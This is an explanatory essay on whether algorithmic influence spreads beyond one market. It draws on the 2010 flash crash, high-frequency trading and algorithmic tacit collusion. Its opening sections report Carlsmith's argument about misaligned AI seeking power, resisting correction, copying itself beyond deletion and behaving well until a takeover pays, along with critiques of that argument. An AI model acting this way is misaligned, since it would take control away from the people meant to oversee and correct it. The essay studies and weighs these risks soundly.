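# When algorithms dominate one market, does their influence stay there? Evidence from trading, social media feeds and automated pricing

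## What it means for an algorithm's influence to stay in one market

Programs now make many decisions that people used to make one at a time, such as which shares to buy and at what price, which post a user sees next, and what to charge for a litre of petrol or a month in a flat. In some markets they make most of the fast decisions. The traders, users, drivers and tenants in those markets feel the results first, but the effects may or may not reach anyone else. A fall in share prices can be over before anyone off the exchange has heard of it, or it can reduce the savings of people who have never placed a trade. A change to a social media feed might affect only how long people scroll, or it might also affect how they vote.

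Whether an algorithm's influence stays in one market matters to regulators, because a supervisor's powers tend to end where its market does. It also matters in the debate over advanced AI. Some researchers fear that a misaligned AI system, one whose goals differ from those its designers intended, could turn to power-seeking, meaning it would act to gain or keep control over people or resources in ways its designers did not intend. If such a system gained power in one area, such as finance, could it extend that power to others? Markets that software already dominates offer some evidence, though the programs in them are much simpler than the systems these researchers have in mind.

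### From a trillion dollars of damage to disempowerment

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith broke the fear of power-seeking AI into six premises about the world up to 2070. He gave each premise a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Probability that all hold so far |
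|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
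| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, say causing over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This scales to the point of permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: it drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers very lightly, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The argument is still in use, and *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, builds a version of it from five core claims.

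The step from premise 4 to premise 5 concerns confinement. Premise 4 describes a disaster on a scale that countries have lived through. A trillion dollars is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and Carlsmith cites an estimate of some $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States alone. Premise 5 describes permanent disempowerment, which, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), requires that people lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and lose for good any realistic means of regaining it. People could be numerous and well off and still be disempowered in this sense, but an AI system that merely takes over a task people used to do has not disempowered them.

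Carlsmith gives this step a 40% chance, so by his estimate the trouble stops short of disempowerment in 60% of the futures in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. He had several reasons for thinking it might stop. A system would have trouble getting more computing power, because chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. Defenders will have AI of their own. Bad incidents lead to recalls, new laws and sometimes bans, and he points to nuclear accidents, which reduced the use of nuclear power in countries like the US. But he also thought that some actors would skip costly precautions, putting pressure on careful ones, and that a system with long-term goals might behave well for years, until seizing power was worth the risk.

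Carlsmith considers an outcome in which humans neither correct a misaligned AI system nor lose all their power to it. They might be unable to remove the system, for example because it had made too many copies of itself to delete without shutting down the internet, but still keep some power by compromising with it or limiting its impact to "some contained domain". He calls such scenarios somewhat strange and does not analyse them in depth, but he doubts that the arrangement would last. A system with long-term goals that had already taken power and resisted correction would still have a reason to seek more power, and it would keep having chances to do so.

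A system built for a single job can still have influence outside that job's domain. One that was good only at manipulating people could change the result of an election, and a well-coordinated set of specialised systems can end up acting like a general one. But Carlsmith considers an AI much less dangerous if it is good at one kind of scientific research and bad at hacking, persuasion and military strategy.

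In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doubts that AI systems would be motivated to seek so much power. He accepts that power, like money, is useful for many goals. But most people who want money would not rob a bank for it, because they care about other things too, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. He argues that premise 5 requires showing that AI systems would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower everyone, and he finds that the leading arguments don't show this. If he is right, a system might well try to keep its position in one market without trying to expand beyond it. His argument bears on whether there will be systems with long-term goals that seize power and resist correction. Carlsmith's doubt about contained domains already assumes such a system, so Thorstad's argument doesn't quite answer it.

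*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) does not assume that any AI system has a motive of that kind. The paper argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people largely because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation, and that AI could weaken this dependence in each of them. It also argues that harmful influence can spread between the three as easily as good influence, so misalignment in one should not be expected to stay there. It gives the example of the tobacco industry, which for decades used its economic power to shape both government policy and public attitudes. The example is fair, but influence spread in all of the paper's historical examples, so they don't show how often it stays within one system. Finding that out also requires looking at cases where little influence spread.

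### Domains, channels and two kinds of spillover

A domain is a bounded area of activity with its own participants and rules, such as stock trading, a social media feed or the rental market. Traffic in a small town is also a domain, with drivers as its participants and the highway code as its rules. Suppose many of the drivers follow a navigation app, and one morning the app starts sending them down a residential street to avoid a queue. The people who live there, some of whom don't own a car, get the noise and fumes.

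That is a spillover of effects, a change that software causes outside a domain by what it does inside it, whether or not anyone intended the change. The channel is the link that carries the effect out of the domain. Here it is the street, which drivers and residents share. In finance and politics, the channels are harder to see. They include arbitrage (buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, which pulls the two prices together), news reports, votes and household budgets.

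If the town council decided that the app's owner had the best data and let the company choose where new houses may go, that would be a spillover of control: the software, or whoever owns it, would decide matters outside the domain where it was deployed. Outside effects can easily occur without a spillover of control. Residents might put up with the noise for years without the company gaining a say over anything but routes. The tobacco campaign was a spillover of control by owners, with no software involved. Control is much closer than outside effects to what Carlsmith's fifth premise describes, and outside effects are not evidence of control, however many there are.

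*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws a similar distinction between risks whose consequences fall mainly on those involved in an activity and risks with "spillover" reach, which often take the form of externalities (costs or benefits that fall on third parties). Chin's distinction depends on who is affected, whereas a domain is an area of activity. If an investor loses money on shares and then falls behind on the mortgage, the effect has spread beyond the stock market even though the investor was involved from the start. Chin also distinguishes first-order effects from the second-order effects that follow from them, such as political unrest after mass unemployment. Second-order effects are harder to trace to a program because many other causes have had time to act.

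The boundary between domains is partly a matter of choice, and that choice affects whether an algorithm's influence counts as staying in one domain. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the markets in shares and other securities, while the Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates most trading in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The two markets have separate rules, but they look more like one domain when judged by their participants, since the same firm can trade in both. A price shock that spreads from derivatives to shares is therefore much weaker evidence of influence beyond a domain than one that reached wages or elections would be.

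### Three kinds of software

A high-frequency trader is a firm that competes on speed, using software that trades very often, holds positions briefly and completes trades within thousandths or millionths of a second. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading*, a 2016 briefing for Congress, says that the term has no legal definition in the US and cites estimates that such trading made up roughly 55% of the volume in US shares at the time. The CFA Institute's *High-Frequency Trading* (2019) adds that these firms send out a great many orders for every trade they complete. Much of the debate about them concerns liquidity, which is how much people can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) found that trading by algorithm had improved liquidity in normal conditions, but that some types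 of it may make periods of stress worse, a concern that the crash of 6 May 2010 made famous.

A recommender system chooses and orders the posts or videos that each user sees. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) defines the term broadly, as any fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information to users or determine its order or prominence, including in search results. Read literally, that seems to cover even a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Most of the controversy is about engagement ranking, which orders content by how likely users are to click, comment, share or keep watching.

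A pricing algorithm sets or recommends prices from data on costs, demand and rivals. The main worry about such algorithms predates them. It is what economists call tacit collusion, in which prices stay above the competitive level without any agreement between the sellers. In *Misconceptions about tacit collusion*, Paul de Bijl, chief economist of the Dutch competition authority, explains the idea with two ice-cream sellers on a beach who set their prices separately each morning. Either could take the other's customers by charging less, but the rival would see it and cut his own price the next day, leaving both worse off from then on. If both understand this, they can keep charging too much without communicating.

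Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, worked out when the high price holds. Say the two sellers can make €100 a day between them at the high price, and that a price war would leave them with no profit beyond the normal. A seller who keeps to the high price earns €50 a day for as long as the peace lasts. One who slightly undercuts the other gets the whole €100 today and nothing afterwards. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a euro tomorrow is worth to a seller today. Keeping to the high price is then worth

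50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50 / (1 − δ),

which is at least 100 whenever δ is at least 1/2. With n sellers the threshold rises to 1 − 1/n, because each has a smaller share to protect and more to grab. If δ were 0.6, two sellers could keep the high price and three could not.

The "day" in this model stands for the time a rival needs to notice a price cut and respond. Software can shorten that to hours or minutes. A euro an hour from now is worth almost as much as a euro now, so δ moves towards 1, and a seller who undercuts has only an hour in which to profit. Ivaldi and colleagues therefore list frequent interaction and transparent prices among the things that make collusion easier. But the model should not be given too much weight, because a day is already so short that δ is close to 1 for nearly any business, which would make collusion possible almost everywhere that rivals are few and can see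 each other's prices. As Ivaldi and colleagues admit, the theory is little help in predicting whether a particular industry will collude, so that question can only be settled with data from real markets.

Competition authorities can do little about tacit collusion even when they suspect it. The U.S. Supreme Court described it as "not in itself unlawful" in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson* (1993). De Bijl explains that European and Dutch law are similar, because a violation requires evidence of an agreement or communication between the sellers. With tacit collusion there is no such evidence, although buyers lose much as they would to a cartel.

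### What to ask of each case

Trading, feeds and pricing have little in common apart from the software, so it helps to ask the same things about all of them.

- What did the software decide? A program that sets a price has a different kind of influence from one that suggests a price to a manager who can refuse it.
- By which channel did effects leave the domain, if they left at all? When nobody can name a channel, an outside change that happened at the same time may be a coincidence.
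- How large were the effects, and how long did they last? Carlsmith's fifth premise is about a permanent loss, and a price that recovers in minutes is a long way from that.
- Who could stop them, and did they? It might have been the owner, a regulator, a court, or users who could simply leave.
- Who gained? An owner who profits has both the means and a reason to carry influence into other domains, as the tobacco companies did.
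- Would people doing the same job by hand have caused the same thing? De Bijl's ice-cream sellers have no software at all and still end up overcharging the whole beach. High prices in a market full of pricing algorithms are therefore not enough to show that the algorithms raised them. For that one needs a comparison, such as the same market before the software arrived, or similar sellers who never bought it.

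## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices dropped steeply for a few minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%. At the lowest point, shares had lost almost $1 trillion in value, according to a university news item (UC Santa Cruz, 2016). Traders now call a steep fall that largely reverses within minutes a flash crash. Writers on AI risk have used this one as an example of programs interacting in ways nobody planned.

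The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the SEC investigated the crash together. In their preliminary report, they found no evidence of hacking, terrorism or a typing error, Compliance Week reported at the time. They released their final report on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The report is still the standard account, although people have disputed parts of it ever since.

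### From 2:32 to 3:08

The crash started in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something on a later date at a price agreed now. The E-mini S&P 500 is a future on an index of 500 large American companies. Its holder gains or loses $50 for each point the index moves, and in May 2010 a contract was worth about $55,000. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) describes it as the busiest product based on US share indexes and the one that does most to set the price of the market as a whole.

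Prices had been volatile since the morning, and fewer orders than usual were waiting in the market. At 2:32 p.m. (all times are New York time), a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute. The program had no instructions about price or how long the sale should take. The staff report did not name the company, but the press soon identified it as Waddell & Reed.

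High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought many of the first contracts, as did longer-term investors and arbitrageurs who sold shares or funds against them. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the high-frequency traders were largely trading with one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the report's figures for the worst seconds. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The price fell another 1.7%. Orders to buy had shrunk from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million, or fewer than 1,050 contracts.

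At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. This safeguard is triggered when a cascade of waiting orders would move the price more than six index points at once. During the pause traders can enter, change or cancel orders, and the market reopens with an auction. CME Group, which owns the exchange, puts the E-mini's low at 1,056 points, in the second the pause began. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

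Many individual shares kept falling after that. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000. These prices were stub quotes, set far from market value, which market makers posted only because they were required to quote a price and never expected anyone to accept. By 3:08 the E-mini was back near its level before the drop, and most shares had returned to normal prices.

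### A sale that speeds up when trading does

A volume target is meant to sell more when the market can absorb more. But volume counts trades, which can increase without any new buyers. If the market trades 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program, with its 9% target, sells 1,800 in the next. If traders who don't want to keep what they have bought then start passing contracts among themselves and volume reaches 60,000, the program sells 5,400, even though no new buyer has come.

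The program's own sales also count towards the volume it follows, as do the trades that result from them. Say that each contract it sells changes hands *m* times within a minute, counting the first sale, and that all other trading comes to *u* contracts a minute. The program's sales in the next minute are then 0.09 × (*u* + *m* × this minute's sales), and as long as *m* is small enough they settle at

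0.09*u* / (1 − 0.09*m*).

With *u* at 20,000, this gives:

| Times each contract changes hands in a minute | Contracts the program ends up selling per minute |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 2,000 |
| 5 | about 3,300 |
| 8 | about 6,400 |
| 10 | 18,000 |
| 12 | no ceiling; sales grow every minute |

The loop therefore stays fairly weak until contracts change hands about eleven times, when it suddenly escalates. This sketch leaves out prices, and nobody has shown that the market crossed that threshold. Still, the program sold much faster than it would have on an ordinary day. Over the three previous days, the E-mini market traded an average of about 5,900 contracts a minute. At that pace, a 9% rule sells around 530 a minute and needs about two hours and twenty minutes to complete the whole order. On 6 May the program sold an average of about 2,600 a minute up to the pause. Part of that increase must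 have come from heavy trading in a nervous market that the program did not cause.

For a rough comparison, the staff report says the same company had made a sale of at least this size within the previous year, using both manual trading and programs that took price and time into account. Selling the first 75,000 contracts that way took more than five hours. A person told to sell 9% of volume regardless of price could have done the same damage as the algorithm, but would have had to keep selling while watching the price collapse.

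### What the high-frequency traders did

The best evidence on who traded with whom is in the paper by Kirilenko and three colleagues, all of whom had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. They used confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which identified the accounts on both sides and covered more than 15,000 accounts. They classed an account as an intermediary if, on the three days before the crash, it bought and sold throughout the day but kept its position small and ended each day with roughly the position it started with. They classed the 16 busiest intermediaries as high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, as market makers. The 16 high-frequency traders accounted for about a third of all trading.

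The intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. While the price was falling on 6 May, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 contracts more than long-term buyers bought, a gap about as large as the program's sales. Intermediaries can buy from a seller now and sell to a buyer who arrives a few minutes later, but this gap was far more than they could hold. In the economic models that the paper draws on, such an imbalance is enough to cause a crash even without bad news, because the price has to fall until someone else is willing to buy.

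Kirilenko and colleagues compared, second by second, how traders' holdings moved with the price. They found a significant change during the fall for the market makers, but not for the high-frequency traders. The high-frequency traders normally traded just ahead of small price moves. On the days before the crash, they accounted for 34% of aggressive buying overall, in which a trader accepts a price already on offer, but for 58% of it in the last 100 contracts before the price ticked up. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. The market makers kept the contracts they had bought until after the pause.

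High-frequency traders may still have contributed to the crash. A firm that always sells its contracts quickly does little harm when there are plenty of buyers, but much more when there are almost none. A 2011 version of the same paper concluded that these firms had made the volatility worse, according to Boulton, Braga-Alves and Kulchania (2014) in *The Flash Crash*. The published version draws no causal conclusion from the fact that holdings and prices moved together. It also covers only completed trades in one market. In the stock market, the regulators found that some high-frequency traders sold aggressively while others reduced their trading or stopped.

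No one in the E-mini market had a duty to keep buying, but the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) has market makers that do. Boulton and colleagues found that the NYSE's share of trades in the stocks they studied rose from about 23% on 5 May to between 28% and 29% on the day of the crash. They suggest that these market makers stepped in where the fast firms had left. But they also found some support for another explanation, that the NYSE's quotes were delayed and arbitrageurs were selling there at prices no longer available elsewhere.

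### Arbitrage as the channel

Arbitrage spread the fall from futures to shares. SPY is an exchange-traded fund (a fund whose own shares trade on an exchange) that holds shares in the companies in the S&P 500, and each SPY share costs about a tenth of the index. Suppose the index is at 1,100, so that an E-mini contract is worth $55,000 and a share of SPY $110. Heavy selling pushes the E-mini down to 1,090, or $54,500. An arbitrageur can buy one contract and sell 500 shares of SPY for $55,000. Both follow the same 500 companies, so later moves in the index cancel out, and the arbitrageur keeps the $500 difference once the two prices meet again.

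Buying the E-mini props up its price, and selling SPY pushes SPY's price down. SPY is then cheap compared with the shares it holds, so other traders can buy SPY and sell those shares. Others skip SPY and buy the E-mini while selling the shares. None of these traders needs an opinion about Procter & Gamble to sell its shares, which fell from over $60 to $39.37 in about three and a half minutes.

Account records give a rough size for this flow. Kirilenko and colleagues found that most of the 34,000-contract gap went to traders who were probably selling shares at the same time. If those traders offset what they bought, they sold roughly $1 billion or more of funds and shares in 13 minutes. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, also describes arbitrage spreading the disruption to other venues within minutes.

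Arbitrage also seems to have done harm by stopping. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, in a *Management Science* paper also called *The Flash Crash*, present what they call suggestive evidence that the link between markets broke down just before the worst of the fall. Yueshen explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that a seller in one market can normally reach buyers in all the others because arbitrageurs carry the orders across. When they stop, the seller has only local buyers. When the gap was widest, someone could have bought the E-mini for over 1% less than SPY was selling for, but nobody was taking that arbitrage profit. This can fit the regulators' account if arbitrageurs carried the selling across for about the first ten minutes and then stopped. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, also found that the splitting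 of trading among many venues helps explain the most extreme price moves.

Prices also fell in other countries. Jansen (2021), in *The International Spillovers of the 2010 U.S. Flash Crash*, studied 148 firms with shares trading in Argentina, Brazil, Chile or Mexico and estimated price falls of up to 10% within minutes. The falls were about as large as expected from how closely such shares usually follow American ones, with no sign of extra panic. Canada's index fell by more than 3%. Europe's exchanges had closed three hours earlier, and American prices had largely recovered before European trading resumed.

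All of these effects, including the spread from futures to shares, occurred within financial markets. The Latin American falls are a more interesting spillover because they hit companies whose shareholders may never have traded in Chicago, but they were also falls in share prices.

### Other suspects

CME didn't accept that the fund's sale was to blame. An internal document said that the sale only "superficially appeared to be anomalous activity", according to a Reuters story that Little Green Footballs reposted as *Waddell is Mystery Trader in Market Plunge*. The regulators' numbers partly support this view. The program sold 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 afterwards, at a faster rate, while the price was rising. Selling at that speed was evidently not enough to cause a crash by itself. The market also had to have almost no buyers left, and the program's earlier selling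 had helped to cause that shortage.

Eric Hunsader, chief executive of the market data company Nanex, called the fund's program a red herring in Euromoney's *Securities trading*. He blamed a trader who bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and resold them all within 50 milliseconds, selling through ten levels of bids. Nanex also argued that the fund had only placed orders that waited for a buyer. That looks wrong, since Menkveld and Yueshen examined the fund's trades and found that half its orders were market orders, which sell at once at the best price available. The rest of Nanex's account is closer to the official one than it sounds. Reselling 3,000 contracts at once is an extreme case of the passing-on of contracts that the staff report described, and it would do the most damage when few bids were left.

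In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working in London, on US charges of spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders that one doesn't intend to carry out, in order to mislead other traders (farmdoc daily, 2015). A large fake sell order, for instance, makes it look as if the price is about to drop. The CFTC's head of enforcement said Sarao was "at least significantly responsible" for an order imbalance that was one of the conditions behind the crash (quoted in HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco*, 2015).

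Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to trying to manipulate the E-mini market, and in 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. His plea establishes that he spoofed, but not whether he caused the crash. The most detailed work on that question is *The Flash Crash* by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016). They examined the whole order book by the millisecond, including orders that never traded, which Kirilenko and colleagues could not see. They concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the regulators' original explanation fits the data. In a simulation, a large sale like the fund's, in the conditions of that afternoon, could produce a crash without any news. They also found faults in the market's data feeds that coincided closely with the start of the fall and with the recovery, but they could not yet tell whether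 these were a symptom or a cause.

Some of the background conditions are also in doubt. Many people blamed the Greek debt crisis for the market's mood that day. Jansen (2019), in *Did Spillovers From Europe Indeed Contribute to the 2010 U.S. Flash Crash?*, measured how strongly European share prices influenced American ones each morning and found the influence mostly weaker on 6 May than in the days before. The test stops at 11:30, when European markets closed, so it can't rule out that worry about Greece reduced liquidity later that day. Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2011), in *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, argued that trading had become unusually risky for intermediaries in the hours before the crash because too many of the people they traded with seemed better informed than they were. Other researchers have disputed their measure of this risk.

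The official account has held up better than its rivals, when read as a claim that a badly designed sale hit a fragile market. As Chilton said the day after the report came out, anyone who wants a single culprit will be disappointed.

### Who lost money, and for how long

Small investors lost money through stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell a share if its price falls to a set level, such as $36 for a share that now costs $40. At that point the order usually becomes an instruction to sell at whatever the best remaining buyer offers. That is a few cents less on most days, but that afternoon it could be a stub quote of one cent. According to the staff report, many of the 20,000 most extreme trades came from retail customers' orders, so people who had placed stop-loss orders as a precaution did worse than those who had simply kept their shares.

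Nasdaq and NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange, afterwards cancelled all trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 level. Sales at 55% below that level stood, as did a sale of Procter & Gamble at $39.37. Cancelling trades also takes bargains away from people who bought while others were selling, which gives them less reason to buy in the next crash.

Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the fund also lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2% to 6% of the order's value, by selling in a market cut off from the others. If the hedge belonged to its mutual funds, that loss fell on the people who had savings in them. This is one of the few ways the crash affected household finances, and the amount is tiny compared with the $1 trillion in the headlines.

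Boulton and colleagues looked for effects that outlasted the day. They paired each of 29 NYSE companies that had cancelled trades with a similar company that had none. Over 6 and 7 May, the first group's shares did 1.77% worse than a standard model of returns predicted, while the second group's did about as predicted. After six trading days, the difference between the groups had shrunk from almost 1.9 percentage points to about a third of a point. Trading costs stayed higher for longer. The gap between buying and selling prices in the first group was 44% wider on the morning after the crash than on the morning before, and in both groups it was wider in the two weeks after the crash than in the two weeks before. Option prices also implied that investors expected bigger swings.

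How much of that was due to the crash is hard to say because, as Boulton and colleagues acknowledge, the Greek crisis was getting worse in the same fortnight. The effect on investor confidence is also hard to isolate. Yueshen writes that the crash caused some distrust of financial markets among ordinary investors, which is plausible, but he doesn't measure it. Savers took money out of American share funds in 2010, but they had also done so in 2008 and 2009, so the withdrawals alone don't show that the crash drove anyone away.

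These studies all measure prices and trading, and none tests for an effect on output or jobs. Any such effect was probably small. A fall in share prices hurts the wider economy mainly if it lasts, because households then feel poorer and companies have to raise money on worse terms. Prices recovered most of this fall within about half an hour. Lower confidence or higher trading costs could still have done some damage, but it would be very hard to detect in economic data for a quarter that also included the Greek debt crisis.

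### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading when prices move too far. The United States already had one for the whole stock market in 2010, but only a 10% fall in the Dow would trigger it, and the Dow didn't fall quite that far. Individual shares had no common rule. After the crash the SEC approved a rule that paused trading in any stock on a set list if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. In 2013 a new system replaced that rule. It lets a share trade only within a band around its average price over the last five minutes, and if the share stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The market-wide rule also became stricter. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall stops it for the rest of the day. Falls of 7% triggered the rule on four days in March 2020.

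The case for such pauses rests partly on the five-second pause in Chicago, after which the E-mini stopped falling. This is only one case, and the price might have turned anyway because it had dropped far enough to attract buyers. Pauses can also interfere with arbitrage. On 24 August 2015, the new rules triggered nearly 1,300 halts, many of them in exchange-traded funds, and traders struggled to value funds when some of the shares inside them weren't trading.

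Madhavan expected the reforms to make such crashes less likely without ruling them out, and later events support this. Jansen (2019) lists a burst of extreme volatility in US government bonds in October 2014, a 6% drop in the pound in October 2016 and a 3% drop in the euro on Christmas Day 2017. Yueshen adds the brief plunge of 2013, which followed a false report of explosions at the White House, posted from a hacked Twitter account. In April 2025 a false report set off a rally instead. The new halts cover American shares, but banks around the world trade the pound directly with one another, so no single exchange can halt all trading in it.

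The crash gave regulators and exchanges more say over trading. Its effects spread, mostly to neighbouring markets, but neither the fund nor the high-frequency traders gained control over any decisions they hadn't made before.

### Compared with October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Automatic selling played a part then too. Many pension funds had bought portfolio insurance, which limits losses by selling index futures as share prices fall. Arbitrage spread the selling to the stock market, which lowered share prices and triggered more sales under the strategy. These sales responded to prices, whereas the 2010 program responded to volume and ignored prices. The 1987 selling was also slower, since people placed many of the orders and the exchanges could barely keep up. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady described this selling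 in January 1988 and recommended circuit breakers, and the first market-wide ones were introduced that year.

After the 1987 crash, the Dow took until August 1989 to regain its earlier peak, so shareholders were poorer for almost two years, and markets around the world fell as well. Yet the American economy kept growing, and the next recession didn't begin until July 1990. The 2010 fall was less than half as deep and had mostly reversed by 3:08 the same afternoon, so it is unlikely to have had much effect on output. But in 1987 the economy had help from the Federal Reserve, which announced on the morning after the crash that it was ready to supply the financial system with money, and pressed banks to keep lending to brokers who might otherwise have failed. The 2010 fall was over too quickly for a similar response.

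## Trading algorithms on ordinary days: investors, companies and learning traders

Crashes like the one in May 2010 account for only a few minutes of trading in a decade. Automated trading may matter more to people outside the exchange on ordinary days, by slightly changing what a trade costs and how much a share price reveals about a company.

Estimates of high-frequency firms' share of trading depend on how those firms are defined. Using data from May 2013, the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU regulator, found that firms whose main business was high-frequency trading accounted for 24% of the value of share trading. When it instead counted every firm that often changed or cancelled orders within a tenth of a second, the figure was 43%. The United States has no regular official count, but the share is still usually put at about half, close to the 2016 estimates of 55%. Meng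 and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, give 60–80% for algorithmic systems, a wider category that includes slow programs like the one that sold the E-minis in 2010. The papers behind that figure go back to 2011. Tobias Adrian, who leads the International Monetary Fund's work on financial sector surveillance, says in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026) that models drive a large part of trading in the busiest markets for shares, currencies and government bonds, but he doesn't give a number.

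### Cheaper trades and cheaper capital

A market maker might offer to buy a share at $20.00 and sell it at $20.02. The two-cent spread partly compensates for the risk of trading at an outdated price after news comes out. Market makers that use software can update their prices within a fraction of a second, so they face less of this risk and can charge a smaller spread.

Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, tested this using the New York Stock Exchange's move to automatic quote updates in 2003. The exchange started with a few stocks and added the rest over several months, so the researchers could compare stocks with the new system to stocks still waiting for it. Algorithmic trading increased in the stocks that had the system, and spreads narrowed, mainly for large companies. Malinova, Park and Riordan, in *Do Retail Traders Suffer from High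 Frequency Traders?*, studied the reverse case in Canada, where the regulator began charging trading firms for order messages in April 2012. They found that message traffic fell by about 30% and spreads widened by about 9%.

Cheaper trading can also help companies that issue shares. Investors pay less for a share if they expect to pay trading costs when they sell it, so the company raises less money. Even a small saving can matter because it recurs every year. Suppose investors want a return of 8% a year after costs from a share whose dividends grow by 4% a year, and trading costs them 0.1% of its value a year. If automation halves that cost, the share becomes worth about 1.2% more.

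A later experiment shows that the way shares trade does affect their prices. From October 2016 to September 2018, the SEC raised the tick size, the smallest step between one quoted price and the next, from one cent to five for about 1,200 randomly chosen smaller companies. Albuquerque, Song and Yao (2020), in *The Price Effects of Liquidity Shocks*, found that shares with narrow spreads before the change lost between 1.75% and 3.2% of their value. That is more than the extra trading costs alone can explain, and they conclude that trading frictions affect what companies pay for capital. But the SEC didn't vary the use of algorithms, so the experiment doesn't show how much algorithms have saved companies.

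### A race every minute

Fast software also adds to the cost of trading. When the price of an index future jumps in Chicago, the quotes for related shares in London are out of date until market makers change them. A trader whose order arrives before a market maker cancels its old quote can trade at the old price, which economists call latency arbitrage. Market makers cover the resulting losses by widening the spreads that other investors pay.

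Ordinary market data don't show these races because they leave out the orders that came too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used every message that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over about nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. They looked for moments when several firms tried to act on the same price almost at once and some of them failed. For the hundred largest companies, they found about one race per company per minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They made up about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

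The average race was worth only about half a tick, but there were a great many of them. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that racing acts as a tax of roughly 0.005% on all trading, or 50p on a trade of £10,000. Ending it would reduce the market's cost of liquidity by 17%, and the sums at stake in share markets worldwide come to about $5 billion a year. Someone with £100,000 in a pension fund that replaces half its shares each year would lose only about £5 a year. These results are consistent with the studies that found narrower spreads, because trading can be cheaper than it was before computers took over and still cost more than it would without the races.

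Exchanges could end most of the racing by collecting orders for a fraction of a second and then holding an auction, which would reward the best price instead of the fastest order. Budish has long argued for this. But exchanges sell fast connections and data to the firms that race, so they have a reason to keep the current system.

Trading profits also give the owners of these firms money to use elsewhere. A founder of Citadel Securities and a founder of Susquehanna, two of the largest American trading firms, each gave roughly $100 million to political causes in the 2024 US elections. Owners can use their profits to gain influence outside the market, much as the tobacco companies did, but so can anyone else who is rich enough. Both founders' fortunes also came from much more than speed races.

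### What managers learn from share prices

Share prices can affect what companies build as well as what they pay for capital. Suppose a restaurant chain announces 200 new branches. An analyst who has counted the customers in its existing branches thinks the plan is a mistake and sells the shares, so the price falls. The managers know their costs better than any outsider, but they can learn from the fall that people with money at stake expect the plan to do badly. They might then open only 50 branches.

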